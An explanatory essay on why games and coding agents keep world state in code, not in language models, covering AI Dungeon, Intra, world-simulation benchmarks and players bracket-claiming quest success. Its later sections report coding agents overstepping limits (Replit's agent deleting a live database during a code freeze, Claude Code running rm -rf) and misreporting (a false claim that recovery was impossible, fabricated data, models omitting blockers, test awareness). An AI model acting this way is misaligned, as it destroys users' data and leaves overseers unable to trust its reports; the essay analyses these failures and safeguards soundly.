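Older text adventures kept a complete record of their rooms and objects. In the mid-1970s, players of Colossal Cave Adventure and Zork steered the story with short commands such as "Go west" (Publishers Weekly, 2020). A parser matched each command to one of a fixed set of actions, and the program then updated the record. The parser rejected most of what players might type, but the program tracked its world as exactly as SHRDLU tracked its table of blocks, so an axe in the cellar stayed there until the program moved it.

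### AI Dungeon and the Book of Essence

Nick Walton, a student at Brigham Young University, first built AI Dungeon at a hackathon in 2019. The game used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to write the story. In the first version, players chose from a menu of actions that often made no sense. In December, Walton switched to a larger version of GPT-2 and let players type whatever they liked, and the model continued the story from there.

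50 Years of Text Games' *2019*, a history of the game, reproduces a session in which a wizard arrives at a ruin to find the Book of Essence and learns that a fire has destroyed it. The wizard tries to fly, falls, tries again and succeeds. The player then types that the wizard uses magic to rebuild the library and regenerate the book, and the next passage describes him rebuilding the library. The program had no record of the book, the fire or the wizard's powers, so it could not check the request against them. The blog AI Weirdness (2019) compared playing an early version to lucid dreaming.

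Walton's company, Latitude, later let players pin facts that the program would add to every prompt. Prompts also included the last eight exchanges so that the model would contradict itself less. In autumn 2020 Latitude added quests, which used a second model to detect text indicating that the player had reached a goal, such as claiming a sword. The game could check only whether the story mentioned claiming the sword, not who had it. Since players could also write narration, they could presumably add that sentence themselves.

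### The treasure chest in Hidden Door

Hidden Door, first released to the public in August 2025, lets players take part in stories set in the worlds of existing books. Bicking (2025), the programmer who had worked on Mozilla's voice assistant, reviewed that release and explained its main weakness with an imagined example. A player finds a suspicious treasure chest and can open it or inspect it for traps, but whether it has a trap is still undecided. The model might write that the chest opens safely if the player opens it, but that it has a trap if the player inspects it. The player's choice then determines whether there was a trap all along, so the player can't be right or wrong about it.

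The game kept some state on "cards" for characters, places, special objects and plot directions. One card listed Bicking's character and a Munchkin called Boq as friendly, and later as rivals. But in the opening chapter, the game kept moving his character in and out of a car without explanation. Later, the sentence that introduced a toll bridge also put coins in the character's pouch.

Almost everything the player tried worked. His character, an etiquette tutor, taught manners to wildflowers and killed a giant slug with a salt shaker that he claimed he always carried. He told the Scarecrow that he had a plan, though neither he nor the model had one. He then typed that he was carrying out his clever plan, and that worked too. But the game did not let him tear out a monster's heart, and his attempt to seduce the monster with etiquette failed.

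Bicking suggests fixes that need little extra code. Before each passage, the model could write down where everyone is and which facts the player hasn't discovered. When it offers a choice, it could also briefly summarize each outcome. In the chest example, it might note "poisoned needle, 40 coins" before offering the choice, and the needle would be there whichever option the player picked. This works as long as the program keeps the notes and the model sticks to them.

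### What a shared story needs

Collaborative storytelling arguably doesn't need fixed facts. Bicking partly agrees in his account of his own game, where he says AI Dungeon and similar games are best understood as collaborative storytelling and "can still be fun". AI Dungeon had 100,000 players within a week of its release in December 2019 and a million by February 2020, when its stories were still wildly inconsistent.

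Human storytellers improvise too. In Dungeons & Dragons, the game master, who narrates the world for the other players, may not decide whether a chest has a trap until somebody touches it, which may improve the session. Players of AI Dungeon are also more like authors with a fast and erratic co-writer, because they can edit, undo or regenerate passages, including any that contradict earlier ones.

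The reply is convincing for facts that haven't come up in the story yet, but less so for facts that have. Readers notice when a character is driving in one sentence and standing on a dusty road in the next, and Latitude evidently thought its players wanted more consistency than GPT-2 provided. The reply fails for mysteries and puzzles, because nobody can work out who the murderer is if the murderer doesn't exist yet. Bicking compares Hidden Door's objectives to a child who claims to be thinking of a number between 1 and 10, then says that whatever you guess is right.

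### "Open the door" in Intra

Bicking wanted to make a game in which players could find things out. He wrote the first version of Intra in three days in September 2024 and published a detailed account of it in July 2025. The game has a small map, a few puzzles and a cast of neurotic characters. A language model writes the narration and dialogue, while ordinary code tracks the player, the characters, the rooms, the exits and the mysteries.

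The first puzzle is a locked door between the Foyer and a room called the Hollow Atrium. If a player in the Foyer types "open the door", the game does the following.

1. It sends the sentence to the model, which rewrites it as an attempt: `<action>Player attempts to open the door</action>`. Nothing has happened to the door yet.
2. The code builds a second prompt from the situation, the attempted action and the roll of a 20-sided die. Because the player is in the Foyer, it adds an instruction for this door. Any attempt to unlock the door or use its computer pad succeeds, and the model should then add a particular tag to its response.
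3. The model answers seven questions in writing. Is the action possible, and is it something the player does personally? Is it trivially easy? What happens if it succeeds? What happens if it fails? How hard is it? Given the roll, the plot and other factors, does it succeed? Do the instructions call for a tag?
4. The model describes the door opening and adds the tag `<removeRestriction>Hollow_Atrium</removeRestriction>`.
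5. The code finds the tag and removes the restriction. The player can now walk into the atrium without another decision by the model, because moving to an unrestricted room always works.

The first step resembles the intent parsing in older voice assistants, except that the model can describe any attempt instead of picking from a list. A tag does roughly the job of a tool call. According to the page for the game's source code, *intra-game* (ianb, 2024), Bicking avoided tool calls partly because Gemini wasn't very good at them. Models normally wait for a tool's result before they continue, whereas a game mostly has to record the change.

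Two steps make it harder for players to declare success. First, the model rewrites claimed outcomes as attempts. When a player types that two characters, Marta and Ama, get into a disagreement, the model turns this into an attempt to provoke one. Bicking also gives the example of "I gloat after disarming my opponent", which treats the victory as having already happened. Rewritten as an attempt to disarm the opponent, it could fail. Second, the record changes only through tags, so if the model describes an open door but leaves out the tag, the door stays locked in the record.

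The questions also help because the model has to describe both success and failure before choosing between them. Without the questions, it would be more likely to follow whatever the player's sentence implied. Bicking found that asking the model for an explicit answer about a point makes it much more likely to take that point into account later.

The protection is still incomplete. The model's output may not follow the die roll, and the model also determines which attempts get the tag. Bicking calls Intra "very easy to prompt hack", meaning that players can type text that the model follows as an instruction. He didn't mind, since they would only be cheating in their own single-player game. Most outcomes also leave the record unchanged and only add to the story, which later prompts include. Bicking wants the code to track whether the player is holding a key, but Intra has no inventory, so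 a key would exist only in the narration.

Keeping the record in code also lets the program give each character only the events that the character could have seen, since the record includes who was in which room. In Hidden Door, Bicking's character sensed that Boq would be an obstacle before having any reason to, because the model had already written some foreshadowing.

### Can a model keep the state itself?

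A designer who uses Intra's method has to write code for every fact that must stay fixed. If a model could reliably predict how each action changes the world, much of that work would be unnecessary.

Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, tested GPT-4 as a simulator of 31 small text games about everyday physics and elementary science. The model received the game's rules, an example or two, the exact current state of every object, and one action, and had to write the next state. In one game, turning on a sink causes water to fill the cup standing in it, so the model had to predict the changes to both the sink and the cup.

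When something did change, GPT-4 predicted the new state correctly at most 59.9 percent of the time. It was better at predicting the direct effects of an action (up to 77.1 percent) than changes that then happened on their own, such as the cup filling (up to 49.7 percent). Many of its errors involved arithmetic, such as working out a temperature.

Each test started from the correct state, but in a real game each prediction would start from the model's earlier ones, including any mistakes. If errors were independent, the chance of getting ten changes in a row right would be less than 1 percent. Many actions in a game change nothing, and GPT-4 predicted up to 73.9 percent of those correctly. At that rate, it would still get ten in a row right less than 5 percent of the time.

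The paper also compares four of its authors with GPT-4 on the five games where the model had done worst. The people scored 80 percent and GPT-4 scored 49 percent. About half of the examples were deliberately chosen from GPT-4's failures, so the result shows that people can do the task but is weak evidence of the size of the gap.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, tested newer models on a related task. The model reads the history of a game and predicts the exact text that the game will display after the next action, along with whether the player has won. Besides ALFWorld's household tasks, the games include science experiments (SciWorld) and simple adventures (TextWorld). The results are in percent:

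| Model | ALFWorld | SciWorld | TextWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, three examples | 56.9 | 49.0 | 14.1 |
| GPT-5, three examples | 67.1 | 49.4 | 44.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77.0 | 73.1 | 49.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the game | 99.9 | 98.6 | 70.6 |

The TextWorld scores are low partly because a prediction with the right facts in different words counts as wrong. Training matters more than size here, since Qwen2.5-7B is a small model. Even at 98.6 percent accuracy per step, a 50-move game would have only about a 49 percent chance of containing no errors.

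The trained model is also of limited use to someone designing a new game. It learned from 40,000 recorded sessions in each environment, and somebody had to write the game in code before those sessions could be recorded. Such a model makes more sense as a practice environment for other agents.

A language model that simulates a game can accept moves that the real game would reject, much as AI Dungeon's quest tracker could accept a sword that existed only in a sentence. GPT-4o-mini won every TextWorld game it played inside the trained model, but when Li and colleagues replayed the same moves in the real TextWorld, only 69 percent of the games ended in a win. The moves of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all worked in the real game too.

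*RLVR-World* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the 2024 games. The model roughly matched GPT-4 overall, mainly because it got better at recognizing when nothing changes. Training raised its accuracy by 34.7 points on those cases but by only 8.9 points on actual changes, where it still trailed GPT-4.

In the most recent test, from *World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model receives a story in instalments and must call tools to keep a record of the story's world up to date. In one scene, a courier carries a card to a gate and a guard uses it to open the gate. The software rejects malformed updates, but it doesn't check whether the guard has the card.

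On the nine cases that all eight models attempted, the models carried out 69 to 81 percent of what the story required, but satisfied only 51 to 74 percent of the required relations between events, such as one event causing another or happening before it. For example, a model might record an open gate without recording that the courier handed over the card. When the models had to build everything except the map, their average score on causal relations fell from 68 to 36 percent.

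The same benchmark also tests how well models predict how a world will develop. No model scored above 0.23 out of 1 when predicting 48 time units ahead. Models did much better when they received the true state after each step, as they do in Intra. The benchmark didn't include the strongest models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and a language model judged part of the results. Even so, the results suggest that a game should still keep its record outside the model.

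### Slice of Life keeps the model out

In *Slice of Life*, Treanor, Samuel and Nelson (2025) describe a game that gives the model no control over the world. The player helps characters in a pizzeria make friends or earn respect. A simulation tracks how much each character likes, respects and is attracted to the others. Fewer than 200 rules determine what the characters want to do, and the same situation always leads to the same choice. Under one rule, for example, being family lowers a character's inclination to be rude by three points.

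The player picks actions from a menu. After the simulation applies the consequences, the program converts the relevant facts into English and has Google's Gemini write a line of dialogue, which cannot itself make any characters friends.

Treanor and colleagues ran one conversation three times with different prompts to see what the facts in the prompt contributed. In each run, the simulation had a character called Claire brush off a man called Simon. With almost no facts in the prompt, Claire's rude goodbye came out as a friendly one, so players would have seen her being nice while the friendship score fell. With the facts included, she was clearly rude. The third prompt added instructions about style, and Claire then mentioned that it was Tuesday and Simon praised the weather, although the game has neither weekdays nor weather.

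These inventions can't affect the score, but some may persist because the model also writes summaries of past conversations, which the program can put into later prompts. The sample prompt in the paper includes a summary in which Edward challenges Simon to a game of Donkey Kong and Keith accepts. This looks like a mistake, and later dialogue could repeat it.

The design makes the simulation very predictable, but players can't try anything that isn't on the menu. Three versions of one conversation can't show whether people enjoy the result, and Treanor and colleagues hadn't yet done a formal evaluation.

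### Letting the model propose changes

In *World-State Transformations for Neuro-symbolic Interactive Storytelling*, Góngora, Chiruzzo and colleagues (2026) let players type any action but limit how it can change the game world. The model reads the player's sentence and the current state, and can propose only three kinds of change: moving an item, opening a blocked passage, or moving the player. Ordinary code checks each proposal and carries it out if it passes.

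Eight people played two short scenarios in English or Spanish, using Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3 70B, and all of them finished both. In the first, a girl has to get into a locked garden, find her turtle and take it to the kitchen. In the second, a gaucho with magical powers has to put out a wall of fire and answer a riddle to free a prisoner. The researchers read every turn and counted the errors:

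| Error | Turtle | Prisoner |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposal about an item | 15 | 1 |
| Wrong proposal about the player's location | 2 | 5 |
| Wrong proposal about a blocked passage | 1 | 6 |
| Right changes in the wrong order | 7 | 0 |
| Player referred to a detail the program hadn't stored | 1 | 0 |

All the item errors in the first scenario came from a nickname. The girl calls her turtle Hojita, and players used that name. The model sometimes copied it into its proposal, and the code rejected the change because no object was called Hojita. The check kept an invalid name out of the record but also blocked a sensible action. Intra's code tries to correct slightly wrong names before storing them, but it would need an explicit list to handle nicknames.

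The code itself caused the ordering errors. It always moved items before the player, so it couldn't handle a player who walked to the kitchen and then put down the turtle.

More seriously, the model accepted wrong answers to the riddle from two players and proposed opening the cell, even though its prompt contained the right answer. The code carried out the change because opening that passage was permitted. Comparing the player's answer with the stored one in code would have prevented this, although a strict comparison would also reject correct answers worded differently.

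Góngora and colleagues conclude that the method seems to encourage creative play. One player avoided the lock by climbing into the garden through a window mentioned incidentally in the kitchen's description. A parser rarely allows that kind of freedom. But the study had no comparison group playing without the method, so it can't show that the method made people more creative.

*Orchestrated Reality* (Huang, Li and Fang, 2026) adds a check on who is making a change. When a player enters a tavern, the model writes the narration and proposes a new value for the player's position. The code tests whether the change has the right format, whether this participant may change that value, and whether the game's rules allow it. It records the new position only if all three tests pass. Permissions could, for example, let players move themselves without letting them move the barkeep.

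None of these checks covers the narration. In one 24-turn session, a character's missing finger moved from one hand to the other because the record didn't specify which hand. About five people had tried the system informally, and Huang and colleagues hadn't yet run their planned player study.

### Players who put success in brackets

Commercial games have also started to connect what players say to what characters do. In Retail Mage, from Jam & Tea Studios, players run a magic shop and can ask to take apart a chair or tear a page from a book to write a customer a note. Fortune (2024) reports that AI drives the game's mechanics as well as its dialogue.

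Two talks on the programme of the November 2026 AI and Games Conference cover AI teammates in shooting games, where a mistake can lose the player a match. *Brains on the Battlefield* (2026) describes a Qualcomm system for Starship Troopers: Extermination. A model turns a spoken order and the live state of the game into a plan for the squad, and the game's existing software handles movement. SayCan divides the work in much the same way. *From NPCs to Teammates* (2026) describes PUBG Ally, a teammate made by the publisher Krafton that talks with players and has already appeared in live matches. Neither talk's summary includes figures on how often the teammates do what players want.

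Where Winds Meet, a free online game published by NetEase, provides the best evidence of what can go wrong. Some of its characters are chatbots that set the player small tasks, such as finding a buried treasure chest, and in return become friendly and occasionally send gifts. In late 2025 players discovered that they could skip the tasks. PCGamesN and GamesRadar report that players could simply write in brackets that they had done what the character wanted, just as the characters describe their own gestures in brackets. One player gave a character a cat this way.

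Players could also repeat a character's last few words as a question until it thanked them and ended the conversation. Kotaku reports that this bypassed the winning conditions of some quests. All three accounts rely on players' Reddit posts, so it isn't clear how often the tricks worked. Players gained only some friendship and a few gifts, and many found the trick funnier than the task.

The tricks suggest that the game let the model judge from the conversation whether a player had finished, although the program could presumably have checked whether anyone had dug up the chest. Rewriting "(gives you a cat)" as an attempt would help only if the game also checked whether the player had a cat. Intra has no inventory, so it couldn't check this, but Góngora and colleagues' system could. When one of their players tried to use an item that didn't exist in the scenario, the model proposed the change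 and the code rejected it.

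## Two coding agents that destroyed data in July 2025

The game Where Winds Meet treated a cat as handed over because a player had typed the action in brackets. A coding agent, which runs commands on a computer as well as writing programs, can make the same mistake about its own actions. In July 2025, a user of Google's Gemini CLI lost nearly all the files in a folder because of this mistake. The same month, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database, for reasons that are less clear.

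### Moving files into a missing folder

Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the cybersecurity firm Cyware, calls himself a "curious product manager experimenting with vibe coding", according to Slashdot. Vibe coding means describing a program in ordinary language and letting a model write it. Gupta asked Gemini CLI, a command-line agent, to rename a folder of experiments he had made with Claude and move its contents to a new folder called "anuraag_xyz project".

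According to a WinBuzzer report in the AI Incident Database, the agent correctly replied that it couldn't rename a folder while working inside it. It sensibly proposed creating the new folder and then moving the files. But the command to create the folder failed, and the agent continued as if it had worked.

The damage came from how the Windows `move` command works. If the destination is an existing folder, the command puts the file in it. If nothing with that name exists, the command gives the file that name. The simplified reconstruction below uses three invented files, and the two dots stand for the folder one level up.

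| Command | What the agent assumed | What was on the disk |
|---|---|---|
| `mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"` | the new folder exists | no new folder |
| `move notes.txt "..\anuraag_xyz project"` | the folder contains the notes | the notes, now a file named "anuraag_xyz project" |
| `move app.py "..\anuraag_xyz project"` | the folder contains two files | the program under that name; the notes are gone |
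| `move data.csv "..\anuraag_xyz project"` | the folder contains all three files | the data under that name; the program is gone too |

This sequence overwrites all but one of the files, which matches the series of moves described in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*. Windows normally prompts for confirmation before overwriting a file when a person types the command, but not when a script runs it.

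A commenter in *Another AI fail*, an online discussion of the incident, objects that moving files to a folder that doesn't exist produces an error. Windows does produce an error when a single command tries to move several files to one new name, so the reconstruction holds only if the agent moved the files one at a time.

One read action after the first command would have exposed the error:

```
dir "..\anuraag_xyz project"
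```

Windows would have returned "File Not Found", and every file would still have been in its original place. Even after the first move, the agent could have repaired everything by renaming one file, because nothing was destroyed until the second move.

Gupta posted his account under the username anuraag2601, in *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*. In its final message, the agent wrote that security constraints prevented it from searching outside the project folder. If so, it could move files to a place it couldn't inspect. An agent can't check the effect of a write without permission to read the result, so developers should avoid giving it write access to places it can't read.

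### A code freeze with nothing behind it

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, which runs an online community and events for software entrepreneurs. On 12 July he blogged about using Replit, a service whose agent builds apps from instructions in ordinary language, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). He was building a front end for a database of business contacts. Replit hosted both the app and the database, according to a press report that the University of Alicante reproduces in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

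Lemkin had told the agent to freeze the code, meaning it shouldn't change anything without his permission. On the ninth day of the project, he found that it had deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

The freeze was an instruction in a conversation. It evidently didn't remove the agent's permission to delete data, since the deletion went through. The rule against changing basic economy tickets in τ-bench had the same weakness. A freeze is reliable only if the platform ties the word to a setting, for example by making the database read-only until the customer lifts the freeze.

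Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database, which the finished app uses. He called this "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible", Dhaka Stream reports. Masad apologised, and the company separated development databases from production ones and introduced safer rollback, according to Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*.

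The agent also told Lemkin that nobody could reverse the deletion. He seems to have believed it, but The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation describes a rollback feature that covers database changes. Masad said the company had backups and a one-click restore, and Replit recovered the data. The agent's false statement could have done more lasting harm than the deletion if Lemkin had given up on the records.

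The other false statements are harder to interpret. SFist (2025) reports Lemkin's accusation that the agent fabricated reports and user data to cover up the deletion. But according to the day-by-day account in Tom's Hardware, he had already complained about lies and "making up fake data" before the end of the eighth day. At least some of the invented data therefore came before the deletion and can't have been an attempt to hide it.

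### Why "panicked" explains nothing

Lemkin published screenshots in which the agent wrote that it had "panicked". Its apology for "a catastrophic failure on my part" is quoted in the headline of *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025). Gemini CLI wrote of its own "gross incompetence". Many news reports repeated these statements, which are poor evidence of why either agent acted as it did.

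When a user asks a model why it deleted a database, the model produces a plausible continuation of the conversation. People who have made a terrible mistake at work often apologise and say they panicked, and models have been trained on many such accounts. The model normally has its earlier commands and their results in context, but no record of the calculations that led to those commands. Its explanation may describe the events accurately, and the user can check that against the history, but the motive it gives is a guess.

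| Statement | Support |
|---|---|
| Replit's agent deleted live data | Lemkin and Masad both say so |
| It did this during a freeze | Lemkin's account; Masad acknowledged the problem |
| The data could be restored | Replit's documentation, Masad's statement and the recovery |
| The agent "panicked" | only the agent's own text |
| Gemini CLI never created the folder | Gupta couldn't find it; press reports agree |
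| The command "likely failed silently" | only the agent's own text |

The last statement is doubtful even as a guess. `mkdir` normally prints an error message when it fails, and it returns an exit code, a number that other software can check to see whether the command succeeded. Either the agent ignored the error or the software around the model didn't pass it on. These faults need different repairs, and we can't tell from the confession which one occurred.

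### When an assumption enters the record

An agent's claim "I have created the folder" and a directory listing that shows the folder are both text in the agent's context, but only the listing is evidence that the folder exists. Once Gemini CLI had treated the folder as real, moving each file into it was a reasonable next step. Jiang and colleagues described agents that never looked up a fact and agents that ignored one they had seen, whereas Gemini CLI relied on a false statement that it had added to its own context.

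Replit's agent did something similar when it wrote that recovery was impossible without trying the rollback. Its statement would have been right for many databases without a backup, but the agent hadn't checked this one. The deletion itself fits this explanation less well, because an agent can have an accurate picture of a database and still delete it against instructions. Checking results would therefore not have been enough to protect Lemkin.

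### Reading back, and what it misses

Reading back means inspecting the environment after each write action and comparing it with the intended result. ACCORD's checker, by contrast, runs before a write action. Reading back also guards against the false success reports that agents produced in the smart-home tests, as long as the software gets the new reading from the device or disk instead of asking the model whether it succeeded.

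The check has to test whether the command had the intended effect. An exit code of zero means only that a command finished without reporting an error, as each `move` in the reconstruction would have done. A better check counts the files in the new folder and compares the total with the number in the old one. Software can run this check automatically, so it doesn't depend on the model starting it.

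Reading back the result of a command protects later steps from an earlier failure. This works very well after `mkdir`, because a failed attempt to create a folder does no harm, but after a deletion it only shows that the data is gone.

### Trial runs

In a trial run, the software reports what a command would do without making the change. Many databases can also run a command provisionally and then cancel it. Suppose an agent wants to remove a few test entries from a table of executives but has misunderstood how the table marks them. The example is invented:

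```
BEGIN;
DELETE FROM executives WHERE status = 'active';
-- the database reports: 1206 rows deleted
ROLLBACK;
```

`BEGIN` opens a transaction, a group of changes that the database can keep or discard together, and `ROLLBACK` discards them. The agent expected to remove a handful of rows, so it should stop if the database reports 1,206. An open transaction can briefly block other users on a busy system, and some databases can't undo the removal of a whole table this way, so the agent should first try the command on a copy.

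A trial run might not have saved Gupta's files. PowerShell, another Windows command line, has a trial mode that lists each file and its destination, but a line such as "Move notes.txt to anuraag_xyz project" looks right whether or not the folder exists. Trial runs are good for revealing that a command affects too many objects, but they may not reveal a false assumption about the destination.

A small change to the command would have been more useful. If the destination ends in a backslash, Windows reports an error when no such folder exists. On Unix systems, the `-n` option stops the equivalent command from overwriting an existing file. Either safeguard would have kept the files from overwriting one another, even if the agent had never noticed its mistake.

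### Copies, undo and permissions

Replit's separation of databases protects against a wider range of causes of data loss. The agent works on a development copy, and the finished app uses another database that the agent can't reach, so a misunderstood instruction, a wrong table name or outright disobedience can damage only the copy. This works only if the agent doesn't have the password to the live system. Somebody must also eventually apply the tested changes to the real data, which may contain cases that the copy lacks.

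Reversible operations limit the damage when a mistake gets through. An agent can move files to a recycle bin instead of deleting them immediately, or save a snapshot before changing a database. But according to Replit's documentation, a rollback discards every change made after the checkpoint, including the user's own edits. In a shop's live database, that could remove orders customers placed since then. Somebody also has to know that the undo exists, which was the problem in Lemkin's case.

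Docker, which sells software for isolating programs from the rest of a computer, describes two losses from late 2025 that other users could not undo. In October the developer Mike Wolak reported that Anthropic's Claude Code had run `rm -rf`, a command that deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation, from the top of the file system. Some weeks later, another developer lost the contents of a Mac, and the drive erased the freed space before anyone tried to recover the files.

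Wolak's logs contain thousands of "Permission denied" messages because ordinary permissions protected the operating system's files. But the agent ran with the user's permissions, so the operating system let it delete the user's files.

A task usually needs far fewer permissions than its user has. An agent that tidies one folder needs access only to that folder and the destination, and one that analyses sales can use a read-only database account. With such limits, Wolak's agent could have deleted the contents of one project at most. But Gupta had asked for the kind of change that went wrong, so any permissions that allowed the task would also have allowed the mistake. Instead, he needed a check on the new folder or a copy of the old one.

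### Obstacles that the final report leaves out

An agent may still fail to pass on the information that all these checks produce. In November 2026 OpenAI found that its new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra in most of its alignment tests, which look for unwanted behaviour. But in two tests the new models more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists this behaviour as "Blocker Deception".

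Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise five sales reports, and one file is missing. The agent gets an error when it looks for the file, then summarises the other four. If it doesn't mention the gap, the user will reasonably assume that the summary covers all five. This differs from the Gemini CLI failure, which began with a false assumption about the environment. Further reading wouldn't prevent this omission, because the agent already has the right information and doesn't report it.

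Adding instructions to OpenAI's coding agent Codex substantially reduced the omissions, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. This suggests that the models can report obstacles when the instructions emphasise doing so. But developers who use the same models in their own software don't automatically get those instructions, and the freeze at Replit was also only an instruction.

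Another reason for caution about the test results is that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). A model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use, so Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading over time.

The software around the agent can reduce this dependence on the model's own report. It already receives the result of every tool call, so it can attach a list of failed commands and missing files to the final message. Some entries would be harmless, such as a failed search that the agent then corrected. But for the five sales reports, one entry for the missing file would be enough to warn the user.
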